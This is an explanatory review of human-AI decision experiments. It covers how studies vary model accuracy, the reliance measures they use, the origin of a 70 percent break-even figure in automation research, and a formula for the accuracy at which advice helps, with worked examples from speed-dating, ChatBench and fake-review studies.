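# Experiments that vary a model's accuracy in AI-assisted human decisions

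## What these experiments do, and where the 70 percent figure comes from

In AI-assisted decision making, a model offers a prediction or recommendation and a person makes the decision. A radiologist may see an algorithm's reading of a scan before writing the diagnosis, and a judge may see a risk score before ruling on bail. To study such decisions, researchers give people cases with known answers, show them a model's prediction for each, and count how often they follow the model and how often their final decisions are correct. Since about 2019, many of these experiments have also varied how accurate the model is, or how accurate people believe it to be.

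Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, 149 of them medical. They point out that a benchmark score measures how well the algorithm performs alone, not what happens once a person receives its output. People may ignore a good model, or follow a poor one into mistakes they would not have made alone. So there may be a break-even accuracy, at which people do exactly as well with the model as without it. Research on cockpit alarms and similar automation has long put that level at about 70 percent, but the figure comes from tasks quite unlike most of those in the machine learning experiments.

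### One trial, step by step

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, used a procedure typical of the field. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online task marketplace, to predict the outcomes of forty real speed dates. For each date, the participant first read a short file that gave the dater's age, field of study and similar details, how much the dater valued qualities such as sincerity and ambition, and how the dater had rated the other person. The participant predicted whether the dater would want a second meeting, then saw the model's yes-or-no prediction and could keep or change the first answer. The daters had recorded what they wanted, so the researchers could mark every answer right or wrong.

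Researchers call this a two-step workflow, or a judge-advisor system (the participant is the judge, the model the advisor). Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 used this kind of sequential procedure. Researchers still use it with newer systems. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) has participants predict something about a person from a profile, rate their confidence on a seven-point scale, read the AI's prediction with a plain-language explanation, and then decide and rate their confidence again. *First Impressions* (2026) applies the same sequence of judging, reading and judging again to online shopping.

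In the alternative, the one-step workflow, participants see the case and the prediction together and answer once. The choice of workflow can affect the result. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who had to commit to a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's prediction agreed less with the AI, whether or not it was right, and rarely revised their diagnosis when it contradicted them. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) compared the two workflows with 300 online participants, who judged whether university students would graduate or drop out. In that task, the two-step workflow increased the acceptance of wrong predictions. The two studies differ in participants, material and stakes, so it is hard to say which difference matters. How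 often people follow a model in a one-step study may therefore not be comparable with how often they do so in a two-step study.

The two-step workflow lets researchers count how often people abandon their first choice for the model's answer, as *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) explains. The first choices also provide an estimate of unaided accuracy, the share of decisions people get right without the model. This estimate can be biased, because people who know that advice is coming may put less work into the first answer. Wang and Baiocchi also note that people's unassisted decisions can change after some exposure to an algorithm. Only 51 of the 274 trials in their review dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. A separate group that never sees the model gives a more reliable baseline but requires more participants.

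### Three accuracies that an experimenter can vary

"The accuracy of the model" can mean three things in these studies. Model accuracy is the share of the model's predictions that are correct on the cases participants see. Stated accuracy is the figure researchers give participants, which usually comes from other data. Observed accuracy is the accuracy participants can estimate from feedback during the study.

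Yin and colleagues varied only the stated accuracy in their first experiment. The 1,994 participants read that the model had been right on 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent of a large set of earlier daters, or read no figure. Model accuracy was 80 percent for everyone. Halfway through, a screen showed participants their own score so far and the model's, so observed accuracy was 80 percent as well. The stated figures were all true. The researchers had built four models that reached those figures on 500 daters held back for testing, but made identical predictions on the forty dates in the experiment. Any difference in behaviour between the groups therefore came from the stated number.

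Observed accuracy is harder to vary, because making a model look worse requires changing its predictions, and then the groups no longer receive the same advice. A group that follows the model less may be reacting to its record or to less plausible predictions. Yin and colleagues avoided this problem in their third experiment. They set the model's accuracy at 55, 80 or 100 percent on the first twenty dates, depending on the group, and then showed participants the feedback screen. On the last twenty dates, every group received the same predictions, 80 percent of them correct, and the researchers compared the groups only on those dates.

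### Following the model and being right

The simplest measure of behaviour is the agreement rate, the share of all cases in which the person's final decision matches the model's prediction. The switch rate is the share of cases in which the person changed to the model's answer, counting only cases where their first answer differed from it. One-step designs have no switch rate because the person gives no answer before seeing the model's.

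A high agreement rate need not mean that anyone relied on the model. Take a yes-or-no task and a model that is right on 80 of 100 cases. A skilled participant is also right on 80, and makes mistakes independently of the model. The two will both be right on 64 cases and both wrong on 4, which makes 68 agreements before the participant has seen a single prediction. A second participant guesses at random and so starts with 50 agreements. Suppose that neither ever abandons an answer that the model shares, and that the skilled participant switches 8 times and the guesser 26 times:

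| | Skilled participant | Guesser |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements before seeing the model | 68 | 50 |
| Disagreements | 32 | 50 |
| Switches to the model's answer | 8 | 26 |
| Agreement rate | 76% | 76% |
| Switch rate | 25% | 52% |

The agreement rates are identical, yet the guesser switches to the model's answer about twice as often. Raees and Papangelis make the same objection, that agreement does not show whether the person was already right or what the advice changed. Agreement rates also vary less than switch rates in real data. In the first experiment of Yin and colleagues, the groups' average agreement rates ranged from 73 to 89 percent, while their switch rates ranged from 20 to 60 percent. Before the feedback screen, stated accuracy explained 6.1 percent of the variance in switch rates but only 3.6 percent of the variance in agreement rates.

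The switch rate does not measure whether switching was wise. On the skilled participant's 32 disagreements with the model, the model is right in 16 and the participant in the other 16. If all 8 switches fall on cases where the model is right, the participant finishes with 88 correct answers. If they all fall on cases where it is wrong, the total is 72, which is worse than working alone. Researchers therefore need aided accuracy, the share of final decisions people get right with the model's help, which they compare with unaided accuracy. Many also report overreliance, the rate at which people accept wrong predictions. In a one-step design, that rate includes people who would have made the same mistake without the model.

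Yin and colleagues also asked participants how much they had trusted the algorithm's predictions, on a scale from one ("I didn't trust it at all") to ten ("I fully trust it"). Such self-reports are a poor measure of behaviour. Spillner and colleagues found only a weak correlation between reported trust and how far people went along with the AI, and concluded that researchers should treat the two separately.

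### How automation researchers arrived at 70 percent

Long before these experiments, human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, asked how reliable an automatic aid must be to be worth having. They mostly studied diagnostic aids, which sound an alarm when they detect a fault, an enemy or a collision course. These researchers define "reliability" as the share of events the aid classifies correctly, whether it sounds an alarm or stays silent, so it corresponds to model accuracy.

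Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon gathered the evidence in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), which covers 20 studies and 35 data points, according to its abstract. The fullest account of their method is in *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration that lists 16 qualifying studies and the same 35 comparisons. To qualify, a study had to compare people using an imperfect aid with people working from the raw data alone. The aid's users had to have access to all the raw data and know from training or instructions that the aid made errors. The study also had to report enough detail to calculate the aid's reliability.

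Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison 1 if people did significantly better with the aid than without it, −1 if significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons scored 2 or −2 because the study tested several levels of reliability and one was significantly better or worse than another that itself differed from the baseline. Wickens and Dixon then fitted a straight line to predict the score from reliability. The line rose with reliability and crossed zero at 0.70, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77. Below that point, an aid was more likely to hurt performance than to help it.

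This is a rather rough instrument. A score that depends on statistical significance treats a large effect in a small study as no effect, and a trivial effect in a large study as a full success. Rein and colleagues therefore redid the analysis with effect sizes: the difference between aided and unaided performance, divided by the standard deviation. They kept nine of the earlier studies, dropped others mainly because these lacked a usable comparison with an unaided baseline, and added three. That left 34 comparisons from 12 studies. The fitted line was

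effect size = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64,

which crosses zero at a reliability of 0.65.

The second estimate is close to the first but much less certain. The team resampled its 34 comparisons a million times and got a 95 percent interval of 0.39 to 0.72 for the crossing point. That interval is probably too narrow, because the resampling treated the comparisons as independent although many came from the same study. Reliability accounted for about a quarter of the variation in effect size.

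The individual results cast more doubt on a general threshold than the interval does. Among aids that were 60 to 67 percent reliable, effect sizes ranged from −2.37, in a simulated flight, to 3.23, in an artificial visual search task, both extremely large. All nine negative effects in the data came from two studies by one research group: *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) and a 2007 flight simulation by Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley. In both, participants handled several tasks at once, and the aided task was not the main one. In the other ten studies the aid never lowered average performance, so without these two there would be no crossing point to estimate.

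The aviation agency wanted a threshold for judging its Conflict Probe, a program that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft may come too close. Another difficulty was that an alarm's measured accuracy depends heavily on how many easy non-events are counted. The program's reliability was above the whole confidence interval if the team credited it with a large number of aircraft pairs it had rightly ignored, and below the interval if they credited it with none.

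### Depending on an aid that does not help

The break-even point matters because people seem to keep using an aid after it becomes too unreliable to help. If they stopped, their performance would return to the unaided level. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, put the break-even point closer to 75 percent. They summarize earlier work as showing that people depend less on an aid as it gets worse, but may keep depending on it below that point even when they would do better to ignore it.

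*Human operators' blind compliance, reliance, and dependence behaviors* (Schuler and Yang, 2022) pooled studies in which people performed two tasks at once. On average, operators followed an aid without checking the raw information 56 percent of the time, with results ranging from 26 to 97 percent. This rate rose by about 0.8 percentage points for each point of reliability, so operators do adjust, but gradually, and they still often follow a mediocre aid without checking.

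Besides causing overdependence, a poor aid can do damage by making people distrust it. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), 39 student pilots flew a simulated drone, searched for targets on the ground and watched gauges for system failures. When the pilots were busy, those without an alarm caught 92 percent of failures. Those with an alarm that was 60 percent reliable caught 58 percent if it tended to miss failures, and 42 percent if it tended to give false alarms. The problem in the false-alarm group was closer to distrust, since pilots took 16 seconds on average to look at the gauges after an alarm, compared with 4.5 seconds with a perfect alarm. When the pilots were not busy, every group caught every failure, and even the unreliable alarms made them faster.

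### From alarms to case files

That dependence on workload is the main reason to be cautious about applying the 70 percent figure to machine learning advice. Research on automation, where the figure originated, still uses it. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, took it as the point below which automation harms performance, and chose detectors of 62 to 70 percent reliability for that reason. Their task shows the kind of workload the figure applies to. In each ten-second trial, participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair and also reported whether a person appeared in any of four drone photographs. They could see only one of the two displays at a time, and each switch took half a second, so checking the detector's work meant letting the circle drift.

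People who read a dater's profile or a defendant's record have no second task, such as steering a circle, competing for their attention. The evidence is on the screen, and they usually have time to read it. When there is a second task, an alarm can help by freeing attention for it or harm by interrupting it, whatever the person decides about the alarm. In a two-step trial with a single task, a prediction can lower accuracy only by leading people to change answers that were right.

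The experiments also differ in how accurate people are without help. The drone pilots caught 92 percent of failures unaided when busy and all of them when not, because anyone who looks at a gauge can see whether it is out of range. People can't tell for certain whether two people will want to meet again or whether a defendant will reoffend, and they often do little better than guess. A model that is right 70 percent of the time can be very useful to someone who is guessing, but it offers little to someone who is right 90 percent of the time unless that person can tell which of its predictions to reject. It is therefore an open question whether machine learning advice has a break-even accuracy near 70 percent, or whether the break-even point depends on people's unaided accuracy and their skill at spotting the model's mistakes.

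## Calculating the break-even accuracy before running a study

The effect of advice on accuracy depends on how often people are right alone, how often the model is right, how often both are right on the same cases, and how often people switch to the model's answer. An experimenter can measure the first three before any participant sees a prediction, by having a pilot group answer the cases unaided and comparing their answers with the model's. The experimenter can then calculate the break-even accuracy by making an assumption about switching.

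### The condition for advice to help

Take a yes-or-no task in a two-step study. Let h be unaided accuracy, a model accuracy, and b the share of cases that the person and the model both get right. Let s_c be the switch rate on disagreements where the model is correct, and s_w the switch rate on disagreements where it is wrong. If nobody abandons an answer that the model shares, there are four kinds of case:

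| Person's first answer | Model's prediction | Share of all cases | Share of these right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | b | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | h − b | 1 − s_w |
| Wrong | Right | a − b | s_c |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 − h − a + b | 0 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up gives

aided accuracy = h + s_c(a − b) − s_w(h − b).

The middle term counts the mistakes that the model corrects, and the last term counts the right answers that people give up. Advice helps when s_c(a − b) is larger than s_w(h − b), so the break-even accuracy is

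a = b + (s_w / s_c)(h − b).

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for aided accuracy in the special case where the person's errors are independent of the model's.

If people switch equally often to right and wrong advice, the ratio s_w / s_c is 1, b cancels out, and the break-even accuracy is h. People who cannot tell good advice from bad therefore need a model at least as accurate as they are to break even, whether or not they and the model make the same mistakes.

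If people switch less often to wrong advice than to right advice, the break-even accuracy is below h and depends on how much the person's and the model's errors overlap. The more cases both get right (the higher b is), the closer the break-even accuracy is to h. When the model is less accurate than the person, there are fewer mistakes for it to correct than right answers for it to spoil. Raising b removes the same number of cases from each group, which is a proportionally larger loss for the smaller group. If people switch more often to wrong advice than to right advice, the break-even accuracy is above h.

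Here is an example. People are right 65 percent of the time alone, switch on 50 percent of disagreements when the model is right, and switch on 25 percent when it is wrong. With independent errors, b equals h × a, and the condition simplifies to

a / (1 − a) = (s_w / s_c) × h / (1 − h).

To break even, the model's odds of being right need to be only half the person's. The person's odds are 65 to 35, or 1.86, so the model's are 0.93, which is an accuracy of about 0.48. This is below chance in a task with equal numbers of yes and no cases, so any model that does better than chance would help these people.

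If the errors overlap so that the person and the model are both right on half of all cases (b = 0.50), the break-even accuracy becomes 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575. At this accuracy, in 400 cases, the model would be right on 30 that the person gets wrong, and wrong on 60 that the person gets right. The person would switch to the right answer in half of the 30 and to the wrong answer in a quarter of the 60. Both are 15 cases, so the corrections and losses cancel.

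Complementarity is a harder standard because aided accuracy must also exceed the model's own, which requires (1 − s_w)(h − b) > (1 − s_c)(a − b). In the example with independent errors, people with advice are more accurate than both people alone and the model when the model's accuracy is between 0.48 and about 0.74. With b = 0.50, the model's accuracy must be between 0.575 and 0.725. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) study this standard for any rule that combines two answers and two confidence levels. They conclude that no such rule can meet it once the errors are too strongly correlated, although their simple formula for the correlation limit is an approximation for people and models near chance.

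### Switch rates in published studies

Many recent studies report s_c and s_w under other names. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) use two measures for cases in which either the person's initial answer or the AI's advice is right, but not both. "Relative AI reliance" is the share of initially wrong cases in which the person switches to the correct advice, which is s_c. "Relative self-reliance" is the share of initially right cases in which the person keeps their answer despite wrong advice, which is 1 − s_w. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses the same two formulas but labels the outcomes differently. The people in the example above would have a relative AI reliance of 0.50 and a relative self-reliance of 0.75.

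Schemmer and colleagues introduced the pair of measures in 2023, according to Raees and Papangelis, and ten of the 22 studies in their review report relative AI reliance, nine of them relative self-reliance too. The pair gives the ratio needed for the break-even formula:

s_w / s_c = (1 − relative self-reliance) / relative AI reliance.

But the two measures alone don't show whether advice helped, because they leave out how many cases of each kind there were. With a relative AI reliance of 0.50 and a relative self-reliance of 0.75, people switch to the correct answer in half the cases where they were initially wrong and the model was right, and give up a correct answer in a quarter of the cases where they were initially right and the model was wrong. They gain from advice if the first kind of case is more than half as common as the second, and lose if it is less than half as common.

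The ordinary switch rate pools all disagreements, so it has a related flaw: it can rise with model accuracy even when people's behaviour stays the same. This matters a great deal in experiments that vary model accuracy. Take the same people with independent errors. They switch on 36 percent of their disagreements with a 60 percent accurate model and 46 percent with a 90 percent accurate model, although s_c and s_w are still 0.50 and 0.25. The rate rises because the better model is right in more of the disagreements, and these people switch more often when the model is right. A study that finds a higher switch rate with a better model should therefore report s_c and s_w separately before concluding that people trusted the better model more.

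The best available figures for s_c and s_w come from Berger and colleagues, who pooled ten datasets with 1,229 people and about 41,800 decisions. The tasks ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they adopted its answer 34 percent of the time, so s_c is 0.34. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80 percent of the time, so s_w is 0.20 and the ratio s_w/s_c is about 0.59. People can therefore tell right advice from wrong to some extent, though not very well, and they usually keep their first answer.

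The AI disagreed with the person and was right in 21 percent of cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13 percent. The AI was right 77 percent of the time overall, so both were right in about 56 percent of cases, and people without advice were right in about 69 percent. By the formula, the break-even accuracy is about 64 percent and advice adds about 4.5 percentage points. The team's separate estimates of accuracy with and without advice imply a gain of only about 3 points. These numbers are a rough guide because the formula holds exactly within a single dataset but need not hold for averages over ten datasets.

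With that ratio and independent errors, break-even accuracy varies greatly with how good people are on their own:

| Unaided accuracy | Equal switching (ratio 1) | Pooled estimate (ratio 0.59) | Strong discrimination (ratio 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 42% | 23% |
| 65% | 65% | 52% | 32% |
| 80% | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 84% | 69% |

The break-even point from automation research is 70 percent. One would expect this figure if people are right about 80 percent of the time when working alone and discriminate about as well as those in the pooled data.

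The break-even point depends only on the ratio of the two rates, but how much people gain or lose also depends on their size. Berger and colleagues compared ordinary advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI answer separately and a second person, who has seen neither answer, settles any disagreement. The second person sided with the AI in 71 percent of the disagreements where it was right and 53 percent of those where it was wrong. People taking advice were better at telling when the AI was right, but the procedure was still more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The AI was well above the break-even point, so the gains from siding with it more often outweighed the extra mistakes.

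These small effects make a break-even point hard to find by experiment. In the example with unaided accuracy of 65 percent and independent errors, raising model accuracy by 10 points raises aided accuracy by only 3.4 points. To detect a difference of that size with the usual 80 percent power, a study needs around 3,000 decisions in each group, and more if each participant makes many of those decisions.

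### What an agreement rate implies about accuracy

One-step studies don't collect first answers, and some report little beyond the agreement rate. But the agreement rate r and the model's accuracy a together limit aided accuracy. In a yes-or-no task, a person who follows every prediction is as accurate as the model. Each time the person overrides the model, they either correct an error or spoil a correct prediction. They override a share 1 − r of the cases, so aided accuracy must lie between a − (1 − r) and a + (1 − r), and between 0 and 1.

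The limits are a little tighter when people override the model more often than it errs. If a model is right on 80 of 100 cases, someone who overrides it 30 times can correct at most 20 errors, so at least 10 of the overrides must replace correct predictions. The exact limits are |a + r − 1| and 1 − |a − r|, where a is the model's accuracy and r is the share of cases in which people follow it.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) gives a worked example of these bounds for a model that is right 66.7 percent of the time. If people agree with the model in 66.7 percent of cases, their aided accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3 to 100 percent, as the paper correctly states. For 90 percent agreement, the paper gives a range of 43.3 to 77.7 percent. The correct range is 56.7 to 76.7 percent, because people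 who override one prediction in ten can raise or lower accuracy by at most 10 percentage points.

Their experiment shows that an agreement rate is a poor guide to people's accuracy. In it, 121 online participants accepted or rejected 12 loan applications with advice from a model that was right on eight. They followed 82 percent of the correct recommendations and 65 percent of the wrong ones, an agreement rate of 76 percent. With this advice, participants with that agreement rate could have had any accuracy from 43 to 91 percent. Their actual accuracy was 66.1 percent, almost the same as the model's. They were about twice as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one, but there were twice as many correct ones, so they introduced about as many errors as they corrected. The study had no group without advice, so it can't show whether participants would have done better alone.

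### When people combine evidence instead of switching

Treating the decision as a choice between two answers is a simplification, because a doctor who reads an AI's opinion may instead combine it with what the examination showed. Two theoretical papers from 2026, by overlapping teams, analyze decisions made this way.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, describe a worker and an AI who each hold a set of cues about a yes-or-no question. Each adds up the cues into a score (a log-likelihood ratio), which is positive if the evidence favours yes, negative if it favours no, and further from zero the stronger the evidence. The worker then combines the two scores. Besides the capability of each party, three quantities matter:

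- Overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the worker already has. It describes shared evidence, which is one cause of shared errors.
- Awareness is how far the worker allows for that overlap.
- Trust, written β, is the weight the worker gives the AI's score relative to the ideal weight. At β = 1 there is no discount.

An ideal worker discounts shared cues correctly and has β = 1. Advice never makes such a worker less accurate, because she gives useless advice no weight. A worker who is unaware of the shared cues adds β times the AI's score to her own and so counts those cues twice, which economists call correlation neglect.

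Double counting does harm by giving some evidence too much weight. Suppose a worker has five equally strong cues, three for yes and two for no, and rightly leans towards yes. The AI has only two of these cues, both for no, so it recommends no. If the worker treats this recommendation as new evidence, she counts four cues for no and three for yes, and switches to no although she has learned nothing. If the AI had all five cues, adding its score would double both sides and leave her answer unchanged. The danger therefore arises when the AI has part of the worker's evidence and little else.

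Kong and colleagues measure capability by a number τ, which gives an accuracy of Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a worker with no awareness, advice lowers accuracy when the AI's capability is below

((β + 2λ − 2) / β) × the worker's capability.

With full trust, the threshold becomes (2λ − 1) times the worker's capability. If the worker has less than half of the AI's cues, the threshold is negative and even a very weak AI helps. If she has 90 percent of them and is right 65 percent of the time when working alone, the break-even accuracy by this formula is about 63 percent.

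Below that point, a better AI can make the worker less accurate. An AI with almost no capability produces scores near zero, which barely affect her. As the AI improves, its scores get larger and influence her more, but nine tenths of that influence comes from evidence she has already counted. In this example, improving the AI from chance to 58 percent accuracy lowers the worker's aided accuracy from 65 to 64.4 percent. Further improvement raises it again, because the new evidence starts to outweigh the double counting. By the same formula, a worker with full trust never loses more than about 1.4 percentage points this way, whatever her own accuracy, so the theory doesn't explain large losses.

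Above a second threshold, the AI alone is more accurate than the worker with advice, so the best policy is to leave the decision to the AI. The region of complementarity between the two thresholds narrows as overlap grows, as it did in the switching example. If a worker discounts the AI's advice, double counting reduces her accuracy less when the AI is weak, but she also makes less use of a strong AI's evidence, so the second threshold is lower. For this reason, Kong and colleagues argue that full trust is not always the right target.

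In this theory, as in the switching formula for people who discriminate, the break-even accuracy is never higher than the person's own. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, published in February, reach a less comforting result for a different kind of task. Their decision-maker estimates a quantity, such as a price, and wants the squared error to be small. The decision-maker starts with some general knowledge, whose precision (one divided by the variance) is τ_0, and adds private evidence with precision τ_H. The AI's signal has precision τ_A. Someone who ignores the overlap does better with the AI only if τ_A exceeds

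(τ_0 + τ_H)(2λ − 1).

This threshold applies only when overlap is above one half, since below that the AI always helps. When overlap is high, the threshold can exceed τ_H, so an AI that is more capable than the person can still make the person's estimates worse. With τ_0 = τ_H = 1 and an overlap of 0.85, for example, the threshold is a precision of 1.4. This happens because double counting makes people give too much weight to the shared evidence and too little to what they knew beforehand. In Kong and colleagues' main analysis, yes and no are equally likely at the start, so people have no prior knowledge to underweight.

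Both teams argue that overlap should stay roughly constant as AI improves, because an AI that draws more cues at random from the same pool picks up new and redundant ones in fixed proportion. Overlap would then be a property of the task, and an experimenter could measure it once. The data that Kong and colleagues analysed don't fully support the idea.

### Estimates from ChatBench

Those data come from ChatBench, an online experiment in which 643 workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with help from either GPT-4o or a much smaller language model, Llama-3.1-8b. Kong and colleagues used only the cases where a worker first answered alone and the AI then recommended a definite option, which left 2,199 answers from 315 workers.

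Workers were right 61.2 percent of the time alone and 82.4 percent with the AI, a gain of 21 percentage points. Workers with GPT-4o reached 85.1 percent, but GPT-4o alone would have reached 88.4 percent. Workers with Llama reached 79.5 percent and Llama alone 78.7 percent, not a significant difference. Both systems are old and weak by the standards of late 2026, but they were still far more accurate than the workers. Neither system's accuracy was close to the range where advice does harm, so the data provide little evidence about that range.

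The estimate of trust was 0.285, so workers gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the ideal weight. Even so, they followed GPT-4o in 70 percent of their disagreements with it. The ideal weight is hard to match because it assumes that workers know how reliable the AI is on each question. Workers saw only one conversation, while Kong and colleagues calculated that reliability from up to 50 separate answers by the AI. In 62 percent of cases, all the answers were right or all were wrong.

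A simulation gives a better idea of how more trust in the AI would affect accuracy. For cases where a worker and the AI disagreed, Kong and colleagues replaced the worker's choice with a rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on the question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in 92 percent of disagreements and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama, it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Workers could read Llama's answer and judge its reasoning, while the rule used only their confidence and the AI's record.

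The estimates of overlap and awareness are much less reliable. One method gave an overlap of 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, and another gave 0.48 and 0.37. Awareness was 0.32 by one method and 1, its maximum, by the other. The researchers prefer the lower overlap figures, which range from about 0.20 in mathematics to zero in moral reasoning. If those figures are right, double counting was a minor problem in these tasks.

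### Where the assumptions can fail

The switching formula assumes that s_c and s_w stay fixed as model accuracy varies. ChatBench allows a direct test of this assumption because its two systems differed in accuracy by about ten points. Kong and colleagues compared how often workers ended up right in each of the four combinations of a right or wrong first answer and right or wrong advice, and found no difference between the systems. About 93 percent of the difference in benefit came from how often each combination occurred. However, each worker used only one system and so had nothing to compare it with.

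Other evidence shows that switch rates do change. In Yin and colleagues' first experiment, the stated accuracy alone changed how often people switched. von Felten and colleagues had 46 people decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue, using one AI trained on balanced data and another trained on data with too many dengue cases. With the balanced AI, people got better over time at relying on the advice when it was right and ignoring it when it was wrong. The unbalanced AI disrupted this ability. Raees and Papangelis also report that people accept wrong advice less often when a correct answer is worth more to them, and rely on AI more when they lack expertise and the task is complex.

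A change in switch rates shifts the break-even accuracy only if it changes the ratio between them. If a higher stated accuracy doubles both rates, people gain or lose twice as much but break even at the same accuracy. The rates can't keep rising in proportion, however. As people come to follow nearly all of the model's advice, both rates and their ratio approach 1, and the break-even accuracy rises toward people's own accuracy.

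A simple theory of switching in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) shows why. A worker who wants to be as accurate as possible switches to the AI's answer whenever her confidence in her own is below the AI's accuracy. People tend to be less confident when they are wrong. In ChatBench, workers who called themselves very confident were right 79 percent of the time, and those who were not confident were right 29 percent of the time. Someone who switches only when unsure will therefore switch more often to right advice than to wrong advice, even if she knows nothing about the AI's mistakes. Higher AI accuracy raises this confidence cutoff, so she also switches on answers she was fairly sure of. If an evaluator can see and penalizes reliance on AI, the cutoff drops, so the same person may switch less when observed.

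People who also see the model's confidence in each case can do better than a fixed cutoff. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) derives how confident the model must be before a person should switch to its answer, given the person's own confidence. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses a similar ideal decision-maker to separate two losses that the formula's rates combine. One comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and the other from following it on the wrong cases.

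The formula also assumes that people try equally hard with and without advice. If the prospect of help makes their first answers less accurate than h, the advice must make up the difference before it brings any benefit. A pilot study without advice cannot detect this drop. In the example with independent errors, a drop in first-answer accuracy from 65 to 60 percent raises the break-even model accuracy from 48 to 57 percent.

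Finally, accuracy counts every error equally. When a miss is worse than a false alarm, the experimenter has to apply the formula separately to the true yes cases and the true no cases, and weight the results by how harmful each kind of error is. Amin and colleagues give an example in which accuracy is almost useless as a guide. A disease affects one person in a thousand, so a physician who never diagnosed it would be right 99.9 percent of the time. Suppose a physician and an AI each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people, with independent errors. The probability of disease is 6.5 percent after one flag and 83.1 percent after two. If treatment is only justified when disease is more likely than not, it would require flags from both the physician and the AI.

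## Choosing a task where unaided people are near chance: deception detection

The break-even accuracy depends on how well people do alone, so the choice of task roughly determines how accurate a model must be to help. For deception detection, that threshold is very low. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) summarizes research in which laypeople could tell lies from truths no better than chance, and police officers and other professionals were not much better. When truths and lies are equally common, nearly any detector that beats chance can make such people more accurate.

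Because unaided people are near chance at detecting deception, they have a lot of room to improve, and effects can be large enough to find with a modest sample. The task needs no training in law or medicine, so online workers are reasonable participants. Researchers can also be sure of the right answers if they pay people to write the lies.

The drawback is that when a model is much better than people at the task, they do best by accepting every prediction. Anything that makes them accept more predictions then also makes them more accurate, even if it shouldn't persuade anyone.

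### Fake hotel reviews

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019) used 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. Half came from TripAdvisor. Mechanical Turk workers wrote the other half when earlier researchers asked them to describe imaginary stays. The model was a linear classifier, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. After training on 80 percent of the reviews, it correctly classified 87 percent of the remaining 320.

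Each condition had 80 workers, who practised on three reviews and then judged 20 of the 320, so every review received five judgments. Workers earned five cents per review and two more for each correct answer. They saw the review and any help together and answered once. The average results were:

| What workers saw with the review | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Predicted label ("genuine" or "deceptive") | 61.9% |
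| Label and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| Label and heatmap of the ten most heavily weighted words | 72.5% |
| Label and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Three other groups saw an explanation without the label, and the explanation helped them only slightly. Even the best-performing group scored 12 points below the model.

### How well blind agreement would have done

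These workers were right 51.1% of the time on their own, odds of about 1.05, while the model was right 87% of the time, odds of about 6.7. Under the break-even formula, assuming independent errors, the predictions could have lowered accuracy only if workers had switched to wrong ones more than six times as often as to right ones.

Even in a one-step study like this, the agreement rate allows a comparison with an indiscriminate follower, someone who accepts right and wrong predictions equally often. If r is the agreement rate and a is model accuracy, this person's accuracy is

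r × a + (1 − r)(1 − a).

The first term counts the right predictions she accepts, and the second counts the wrong ones she rejects. Workers who saw the label and heatmap agreed with the model 78.7 percent of the time. Someone who agreed that often, but without regard to whether the model was right, would have scored 71.2 percent. The workers scored 72.5 percent. Blind acceptance could therefore account for all but 1.3 of the 21.4 points they gained over the unaided group.

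The same two figures imply that these workers accepted about 79 percent of the right predictions and 74 percent of the wrong ones. Lai and Tan found more agreement with right predictions in all five conditions where they made this comparison, and concluded that people can to some extent tell when the model is correct. But the difference was statistically significant in only two of the five, and in one of those the highlighted words were random, so the explanation can't have caused the difference there.

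The model is also so accurate that it makes too few mistakes for researchers to study well how people handle them. Only about 208 of the 1,600 judgments in each condition concerned a wrong prediction. Even if all the judgments were independent, a study of this size could reliably detect only a gap of about nine percentage points or more between the two acceptance rates.

### Figures and highlights that should not persuade

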